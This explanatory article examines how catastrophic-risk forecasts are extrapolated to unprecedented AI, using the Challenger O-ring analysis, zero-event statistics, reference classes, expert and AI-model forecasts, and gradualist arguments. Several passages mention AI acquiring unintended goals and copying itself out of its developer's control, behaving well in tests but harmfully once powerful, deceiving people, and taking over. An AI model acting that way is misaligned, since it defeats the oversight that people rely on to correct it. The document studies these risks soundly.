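# Extrapolating catastrophic-risk forecasts to AI systems without historical precedent

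## What it means to extrapolate a risk forecast

Catastrophic-risk forecasting means estimating how likely an event is to cause harm on a very large scale. It covers events such as pandemics, nuclear war, failures of large engineered systems and, more recently, accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) or misuse of it. These events are rare and some have never happened, so forecasters can seldom rely on counting past cases. They usually use related evidence instead, such as accidents with older technologies, the test scores of earlier AI systems, or the number of years without a disaster. They then assume that the patterns in this evidence will hold for the new case.

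The assumption that observations of earlier systems also apply to later ones is disputed for AI. Developers are trying to build systems that can do things no earlier system could, and nothing guarantees that observations of weaker systems will apply to them. The dispute also matters outside forecasting, because companies and regulators use the same observations to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards.

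### Terms

The *record* is the set of past observations used to build a forecast, such as the scores of every chatbot that has taken a given test. A *regime* is a range of conditions within which the same causes produce risk in the same way. Water pipes have one regime above freezing and another below it, so a plumber's summer experience is little help in predicting burst pipes in January. *Extrapolation* means applying a relation that fits the record to conditions outside the record's range. For example, an engineer who has loaded a bridge with ten tonnes extrapolates when predicting how it will bear forty.

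A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the event in question, and the *base rate* is how often the event occurred within that class. A committee that reviewed NASA's hazard analysis after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 used solid rocket motors of a mature design as a reference class. According to the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, such motors fail catastrophically about once in 50 firings, so a vehicle with two of them starts from a base rate of about 1 in 25. The committee then asked how the shuttle differed from the older rockets. A backup seal in its joints suggested a lower risk than the base rate, while the geometry of the insulation suggested a higher one.

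A *tail event* is a rare outcome at the extreme end of a distribution of harm. For example, most floods on a river damage a few cellars, but a tail event is a flood that destroys the town.

The remaining terms are specific to AI, or nearly so. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires new safeguards or revises its estimate of risk. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A *conditional forecast* is a probability that assumes some other event has happened, such as "if a model reaches a time horizon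 of one month, the chance of a major AI accident in the following year is 5%". When the condition lies outside the historical record, as it often does, the forecast is an extrapolation even if its author never fitted a curve to data.

### The Challenger launch

Statisticians have studied one extrapolation, about the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, more thoroughly than most. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, held a three-hour teleconference about the temperature forecast for the next morning's launch, which was 31°F (about −1°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the motors, rubber hardens in the cold, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F (about 12°C).

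The participants had a chart of past O-ring damage against temperature, which Cherry reproduces in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching sheet. The chart showed only flights with damage, because whoever drew it thought the undamaged flights carried no information about temperature. The points formed a rough U, with damage at both the cool and the warm end, and the group concluded that the flight history contained no evidence of a temperature effect. Some engineers argued that night, on physical grounds, that cold and damage were linked, and they wanted to wait for warmer weather. Morton Thiokol recommended launching on schedule, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident later concluded that a careful analysis of the full flight history would have revealed the link.

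Three years later the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) asked what the data available that night could have supported. They used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, ln(p/(1−p)), as a linear function of a measured quantity, where p is the outcome's probability. The National Academies committee fitted a model of the same kind. For joints that had passed a leak test at the highest pressure in use, the committee estimated the log-odds that hot gas would erode a joint's primary O-ring as 8.3 − 0.17t, where t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. This gives an erosion probability of about 1% at 75°F, 33% at 53°F, the lowest temperature in the data, and 95% at 31°F.

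An eroded ring could destroy a shuttle only if gas also blew past it (29% of cases in the flight data), the gas then eroded the backup ring (also 29%), and the backup ring failed. The committee had no observed frequency for the last step because no backup ring had ever failed. If an eroded backup ring is assumed to fail a quarter of the time, the committee's 90% interval for the probability of losing at least one of the six joints on a flight is 1.0% to 11.8%. The committee warned that the interval would be much wider if it allowed for uncertainty about that assumption.

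Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. Postponing the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have lowered their estimate to at least 2%. For comparison, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and that managers put it near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one vehicle. Even with generous error bars, 13% is far higher than the managers' figure.

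Dalal and his colleagues used one type of curve, and Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, tried six. One of them assumed that temperature had no effect, and the data all but ruled it out. The other five gave nearly the same probabilities between 53°F and 81°F, so the flight data gave little reason to prefer any one of them. At 31°F, their average erosion probabilities ranged from 54% to 97%. When Draper combined the models in proportion to their support in the data, the 90% interval for the probability of erosion widened from 50–100% to 33–100%. He also calculated that the combined estimate at 31°F contained about as much information as a single observation, although the record held 138 observations of joints (six on each of 23 flights).

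This is *model uncertainty*, the chance that the method or assumptions behind an estimate are wrong, and more of the same data would not have removed it. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, used the Challenger data to argue more generally that uncertainty about which model holds beyond the range of the data "cannot be data driven". Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, called the extrapolation "enormous". They argued that curves of the logistic family are inherently deficient for making it and that expert judgement should supply the information missing from the flight data.

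None of this weakens the case against launching. Draper found that, for any risk small enough to accept, the wider analysis gave an even higher probability than the narrow one that the true risk exceeded it. This is because people who understood rubber had good grounds to think that failure becomes more likely as the temperature falls. That knowledge fixed the direction of the curve beyond the range of the data, even though the size of the risk at 31°F was very uncertain.

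In Draper's other example, the forecasters had no such anchor. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten leading models of the oil price. For 1986 the models averaged about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51, and the group reported that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. The group had examined twelve scenarios but concentrated on one, and a scenario it neglected was fairly similar to what happened. When Draper included all twelve, a price of $13 became unlikely but no longer out of the question. He acknowledged that this remedy is limited, because nobody knows how much probability to reserve for a scenario that nobody has thought of, or which outcomes to assign it to.

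It therefore matters a good deal whether anyone understands AI as well as the engineers understood rubber. If greater capability reliably brings greater danger, an extrapolation can serve as a warning even when its numbers are inaccurate. If the direction is uncertain, because more capable systems might also be easier to control or better at defence, the oil forecasts are the closer parallel.

### When the event has never happened

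The shuttle engineers had damaged O-rings to count, but many forecasts of AI catastrophe start from zero observed events. Statisticians have two standard rules for that situation.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without it is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the approximation as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, provided they have more than 30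 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a typical case, in which a hospital moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and the first 100 come to no harm. The true risk could still be as high as 3%.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle (Haslwanter, 2015, *Bayesian Statistics*). Dividing three by the number of flights gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the loss rate, here 12.5% (the exact bound is 11.7%). The flight history alone therefore could not rule out a loss rate of one in nine. To support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 from flight history alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

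*Laplace's rule* gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It assumes that, before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, each value of p has a weight proportional to (1−p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n+2). For the shuttle's twenty-fifth flight, that is 1/26, or 3.8%.

When Laplace's rule is applied to AI, the forecast depends mostly on the starting date. About four years have passed without an AI catastrophe since OpenAI brought the current technology to the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022. With n = 4, the rule puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1/6, or 17%. The count could also start in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. Seventy years without a catastrophe give 1/72, or 1.4%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of twelve, although they are consistent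 with the same facts about the past. Over ten years, the short record implies a 67% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the long record implies 12%. Counting in months instead of years changes these figures only slightly.

Neither record is the right one. Most of the 17% comes from the rule's starting assumption, which amounts to an even chance of catastrophe every year before any evidence, and four years without a catastrophe do little to change it. This is why the choice of starting assumption, which Winkler and colleagues study, matters so much when n is small. The long record has enough years to outweigh the assumption, but for decades the programs it covers could not have caused a catastrophe however they were used, so their safety is weak evidence about today's systems. Choosing a starting date requires a judgement about when the present regime began, which neither formula provides.

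Both rules also need trials that resemble one another. The rule of three requires independent events with "a constant probability" (O'Reilly, *Statistics for Business*). A launch at freezing point did not have the same probability of failure as the twenty-four launches in mild weather. The probability of an AI catastrophe is also unlikely to stay constant from year to year, as models become more capable and more widely used.

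### How a record fails

A system's record can stop being informative when the system changes. Over the shuttle flights, NASA raised the pressure at which it tested the joints for leaks from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and investigators suspected that the stronger test was causing damage. The National Academies committee found no significant effect of pressure on erosion in the field joints, so data from the early flights were probably still usable. AI systems change far more, since a developer replaces the whole model, and the new one may plan over days when the old one could only answer questions.

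A system's environment can change while the system stays the same. Challenger's joints had the same design on the cold morning of its last launch as on earlier, warmer launches. Similarly, an AI model that did no harm as a writing assistant may do a great deal of harm once a company connects it to payment systems or criminals work out how to use it.

The measuring instrument can also stop registering. Recovery crews lost one early flight's boosters at sea, so engineers never learned the state of those O-rings, and the chart at the teleconference left out the undamaged flights, which the participants needed to see. Similarly, once an AI model solves the hardest tasks in a test, a much better model gets the same score. This failure is harder to notice than a change in the system or its surroundings, because flat scores look like stability.

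People who study AI risk disagree about how serious these failures are and what to do about them, and they tend to take one of four positions. Defenders of base rates and measured trends say that even an imperfect record is better than unaided judgement, and that forecasts should be based on it until there is evidence that a relation no longer holds. Gradualists expect AI and its effects to change in steps small enough for society to notice and correct problems, adding to the record along the way. Others expect the record to stop applying, because even smooth progress can bring AI systems to a point where past observations are misleading. Some refuse to give numbers because they think nobody can justify a probability for an event without a suitable reference class.

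## The case for base rates and measured trends

Defenders of base rates point out that every event is new in some respect. A city's first tram line has streets, soil and contractors unlike those anywhere else, and its engineers can give detailed reasons why it will open on time. An outsider who has never seen the plans can instead estimate the delay from how late first tram lines opened in other cities. Psychologists call the engineers' method the *inside view* and the outsider's method the *outside view*. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, when people apply both with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate.

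The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments that identified *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of accuracy. In *Superforecasting*, he and Dan Gardner observe that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the case. Tetlock argues that they can do this even for seemingly unique events, because uniqueness is a matter of degree. For example, a forecaster estimating whether an army will catch a particular warlord within a year can check how often armies have caught other warlords in that time. Similarly, a machine that outperforms people in every field would be unprecedented, but it would also belong to broader categories that have precedents, such as new technologies that many people fear and new kinds of intelligent agents.

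Base rates also guard against persuasive stories. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often stories in which a company trains a model, the model acquires goals that nobody intended, and it copies itself out of the company's control. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance. Catastrophe could still be probable, because many other stories could end the same way, but nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities. A base rate includes outcomes regardless of the route that led to them. However, it covers only routes that were open during the period on record, and critics of this position think that AI opens new ones.

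### Catastrophes since 1500

The broadest reference class for an AI catastrophe is every event that has killed a large share of humanity. An AI researcher compiled a list of such events from Wikipedia's pages on wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Above the 1% mark, the frequency of events was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. This puts the rate of events that kill 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

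At 0.2% a year, five centuries would contain only one such event, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve. The list is also uneven. Recorded catastrophes become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because earlier ones left fewer records. Since about 1960, catastrophes have been much rarer. But two statistical tests detected no change in the rate between 1500 and 1900, although technology changed greatly in that time.

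None of the many technologies invented since 1500 has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. The researcher inferred that novelty alone cannot raise AI's risk far above the base rate, and that a forecaster should ask what AI has in common with the things that did kill people on this scale. AI systems can copy themselves, as pathogens do, and may be able to coordinate, as armies do. For these reasons, the researcher added 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate over 25 years. Although the method starts from history, two-thirds of the resulting 15% comes from judgement about AI.

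### Reference classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for closer comparisons to set a *prior* for human extinction caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). A prior is the probability a forecaster starts with before weighing arguments specific to the case. He assembled six reference classes, five of which give an estimate for extinction over fifty years.

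Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the arrival of a much more intelligent species. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans reached their territory. But humans are an extreme case. As far as he could tell, the other seven great ape species have never driven another species to extinction, so the average across all eight is 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. The average across all 450 primate species is 0.1%. He also included mammals introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. His weighted average for the whole class is 6.7%.

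This class is useful because the main arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general. If capable agents tend to seize resources and protect themselves, as those arguments claim, then intelligent animals should too, and biologists can check whether they have. The comparison is weaker on how the harm happens, since hunting and disease may have no counterpart in AI. Humans can also design AI systems, a kind of control that mammoths did not have over humans.

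Estimates of the risk of human extinction from other suspected causes, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, are far lower. The highest is 0.06% over fifty years and the average is 0.005%, because it is very hard to kill every human by accident. Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are probably too low for AI because, unlike an asteroid, it could pursue a goal.

No past technology has caused extinction, so estimating the risk from past technologies raises the zero-event problem again. Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule, the *Jeffreys prior*, which starts with more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. After n trials without the event, the estimated chance of it on the next trial is 1/(2n+2). The estimate was 5% when he grouped inventions that might have seemed threatening in advance into broad categories (his figures imply nine), and 0.6% when he counted about eighty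 inventions separately. The history does not rule out much higher risks, because even if each of nine categories had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would survive all nine about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff thinks 5% is too high, since the formula starts from even odds and ignores how long humanity has already survived.

He put little weight on product defects or past AI accidents. About 58% of American car models face a recall within fifty years, and about 1.4% of new drugs leave the market for safety reasons, but neither threatens humanity. For AI accidents, he fitted several standard curves to the deaths in a database of incidents and used them to estimate the chance of an accident that kills eight billion people. The normal curve gave zero, and the Pareto curve, which allows much larger extremes, gave up to 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and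 he calls the estimates "very tenuous".

His sixth class is governments and companies, which combine many minds and so arguably have more than human intelligence. It gives no estimate for extinction, but he used it with some of the other classes to estimate that AI might come to control between 5% and 60% of the world's resources.

Single estimates of extinction risk in these classes range from zero to 67%. Freitas-Groff obtained priors for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined them. The choice of average alone makes a large difference. The arithmetic mean across the classes is just under 4%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, is 0.03%. Even with just two estimates, 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

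Freitas-Groff argues that people who worry about AI are not relying on a minuscule chance of an enormous loss, since many comparisons give a risk of a few per cent or more. Because only the human effect on megafauna gives an extinction risk above 50%, he concludes that a forecaster who expects extinction must either think this is the right comparison or have strong arguments from outside the historical record. He also infers that AI is much more likely to take control of a large share of resources than to cause extinction.

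Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that a forecaster's choice of comparison at least shows what the forecast depends on. That is useful, but his highest estimate is still more than 1,600 times his lowest. Weighting the comparisons would narrow the range, but the weights come largely from judgements about how AI works, so the forecast again relies on the inside view.

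### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has recently produced two sets of numbers. The first comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe in these questions as deaths over five years exceeding a tenth of the population at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people at today's population.

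The second set comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives AIRO's results as of 10 September 2026, along with the panel's overall figures. AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the global population. The table compares the two sets, using the panel's median expert. It also includes the historical rate of 0.2% a year, counted from the end of 2026.

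| Probability of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI: panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Caused by AI: panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Caused by AI: AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause: expert panel | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any cause: AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: historical rate | 0.8% | 4.7% | 14% |

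The experts put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause slightly below the historical rate, although they attribute a good part of that risk to AI. They seem to expect wars, famines and epidemics on this scale to be rarer than over the past five centuries, with AI making up most of the difference.

All these figures are far below some estimates from people who build AI. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Estimates can also vary widely with the definition of catastrophe. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They judged that, without further intervention, 18 of 24 types of AI risk were each more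 than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. An expert could agree with that and still see a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050.

### How AIRO works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, and allows only one model from each family. The first ensemble was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the process runs again every week. In October, Harford gave AIRO's 2050 figure as under 5%, down from 6% at launch, and later runs may have changed it.

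AIRO's headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. For 2050 the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the median was 6%. The middle two must therefore both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's forecast. The median would be the same if Opus 5 had forecast zero.

AIRO's figures imply a risk of 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% a year from then until 2030, nearly 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. A constant base rate would not produce these changes, and no past record follows this pattern, so the figures must reflect assumptions about when AI will become most dangerous and when the danger will ease.

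AIRO tries to connect those assumptions to a measured trend. Each model forecasts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming capability turns out higher or lower than it forecast. When each assumed its own 75th-percentile score, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

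The expert panel's estimates rose more because its scenarios were further apart. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high in the rapid scenario, and the estimate for the risk by 2050 is five times as high. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. There is no record of a world with such systems, so these ratios are also extrapolations.

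AIRO's conditional forecasts need particular caution. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AI models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast would not show that extra capability causes the extra risk. For example, scores may rise fastest in a world where companies are also cutting corners on safety.

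The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human forecasting. Its main evidence for AIRO's accuracy is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The institute says only that this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasts may now be the best available. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, says that ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. Forecasters have far more past cases to draw on for those subjects than for the death of a tenth of humanity.

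Agreement between AI models is also weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written about AI risk, including published surveys of experts. AIRO's four models have to research their answers, which Kauk's could not do, but they may share the same bias, and taking the median of their answers would not remove it.

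Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. AIRO replaces its models as better ones appear, so its estimates could rise even if nothing else changed.

### The ladder of smaller harms

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 in time to learn from it, so AIRO also covers smaller harms from AI incidents, cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. It uses a series of thresholds, which according to Harford starts at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Harm can reach each threshold through deaths, or through illness or economic damage of equivalent size, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Forecasts for the lower thresholds can be checked within a few years. Harford suggests that we might also learn something about the larger risks from these smaller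 losses.

Extrapolating from small harms to large ones works only if both have the same causes and their relative frequency stays roughly stable. The historical catastrophes only partly fit this pattern. Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity occurred at a rate of about 8% a year, while the rule that held for larger events predicts 20%. A forecaster who scaled up from the smaller events would therefore have put the rate of events that killed 10% of humanity at less than half the estimate based on the larger ones. That extrapolation spans a hundredfold increase in severity, while going from 100,000 deaths to 800 million spans an eight-thousandfold increase. Treating money as equivalent to deaths weakens the link further, because a $220 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would count the same as 100,000 deaths. The institute warns that the thresholds are not forecasts of deaths alone.

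Small harms could also make large ones less likely. Some members of the expert panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the risk of a major AI disaster might fall after a series of minor ones, while a forecaster who scaled up from the minor ones would raise the estimate.

The panel's lower threshold is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031.

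Cybercrime will test a measured trend sooner. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and at the same rate they would exceed $85 billion by 2031. The median expert expects slower growth, to $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

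## The case that gradual change leaves time to adapt

A forecast of the risk in 2050 has to cover AI systems that nobody has built. Gradualists think society can manage without one, because nobody has to extrapolate very far when change comes in small steps.

A gradual approach would have meant launching the space shuttle at gradually lower temperatures. Challenger's last launch was instead 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any earlier shuttle launch. NASA could have launched at 50°F, recovered the boosters and inspected the O-rings before considering 47°F. Most eroded O-rings still held, so engineers would probably have seen the damage getting worse while crews were still returning safely. But the method would have failed if the O-rings had gone from working to failing within a few degrees, if nobody had inspected them, or if managers had kept launching regardless of what inspectors found.

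### The premises

Written out in full, the gradualist argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability grows in steps that are small compared with what people already understand.
2. The effects on the world come later and more slowly than the capability, because companies have to build products and organisations have to learn to use them.
3. The first failures are therefore small, and people notice them.
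4. Institutions such as regulators, courts and companies correct the causes of these failures before larger ones occur.
5. Therefore, society does not need a forecast for systems far beyond today's, because it will have gained the relevant experience by the time they exist.

The argument depends most on the premise about institutions. If the other three premises hold, society gets time and information, but the next system is safer only if institutions correct what went wrong. Suppose the first visible failure comes five years before a catastrophe would. A law meant to prevent the catastrophe would have to be passed and enforced within those five years. Even if capability grows smoothly, it may grow too fast for institutions to respond in time.

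The early failures also have to be survivable. Steamboat operators, mine owners and garment manufacturers in the United States once competed by skimping on safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Learning this way does serious harm, but a country can survive many factory fires and then write a fire code.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades. They divide AI's development and spread into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's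 decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they have needed more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers can expand their tests only cautiously. Even a finished product may spread slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

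Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made sepsis cases easy to identify in the test data but was useless for early warning. Such unexpected failures help explain why organisations that make high-stakes predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime, mostly still use decades-old statistical methods.

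These limits lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about slow impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The argument therefore depends mostly on the delay between capability and effect, and very little on the premise that capability grows in small steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of institutions correcting failures. Automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and the response included circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence. Social media is their counterexample. Investigators can usually work out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is much harder to tell whether a recommendation algorithm contributed to a teenager's depression, and the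 evidence remains contested after years of research. Regulators acted slowly, and the market did not reward safer products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Failures in the second group may be large before anyone agrees that they happened.

Deception by AI systems poses a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation will trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled lesser ones well. If a robot tried to steal paper clips after being told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. But a system might behave well in tests and harmfully once it had power, and researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve detection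 too. If detection doesn't keep up with deception, the early failures the argument depends on will go unrecorded.

Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, which includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, rules that require companies to report incidents, and stronger defences where an attacker would strike. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, Narayanan argued that if weak models spread widely, society can build up something like an immune system as models get stronger (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, 2025). He argued that if restrictions hold for years and then fail, society first meets the problem in its most dangerous form.

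On this view, some small steps happen only because people choose to take them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this creates a dilemma. Releasing models openly promotes competition and gives defenders better tools, but if superintelligence is possible, open release could make it harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor decline to forecast what happens once AI is far more advanced than it is today. They argue that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that policymakers should react nimbly to unforeseen effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

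### Learning from weaker systems

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano relies much more on the premise that capability grows in small steps. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. He called this a slow takeoff and defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

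Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because a fairly small difference between humans and other apes led to an enormous difference in power. Freitas-Groff's high estimate from the extinction of large animals draws on the same contrast. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could improve abruptly once it began to matter. AI companies deliberately work on abilities they expect to be valuable, so he expected those abilities to improve more steadily.

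In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano later agreed that people must succeed on the first attempt with an AI system capable of taking over, because they would get no second attempt. He disagreed that they could learn nothing useful beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. On his account, gradual progress still leaves a final step that nobody can fully rehearse, but it lets people take that step with far more knowledge than they have now.

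Cotra would also like to learn from weaker systems but is less sure that people will get the chance. If AI needs large amounts of real-world data for each new job, harms should appear in smaller forms first, and people could use the previous generation of AI to help fix them. But she thinks it plausible that companies will train a flexible system mostly on simulations and their own internal work. Earlier products would then have done little to prepare the public for its abilities.

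Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses approximate continuity as a working assumption, meaning that general AI capability will not jump sharply if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase only gradually. If this holds, the company can test safeguards on current systems and look for flaws in them as capability rises.

This assumption relates capability to inputs, not to time. DeepMind also considers it possible that AI will speed up AI research, which would make the inputs themselves grow faster. If a tenfold increase in inputs came to take two months instead of two years, capability could still rise by the same amount for each tenfold increase, but people would have one-twelfth of the time to respond.

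### Jobs, misuse and the need for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* persuaded many readers, including the journalist Derek Thompson, about the economy but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he observed that American economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. He was much more worried that AI would help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

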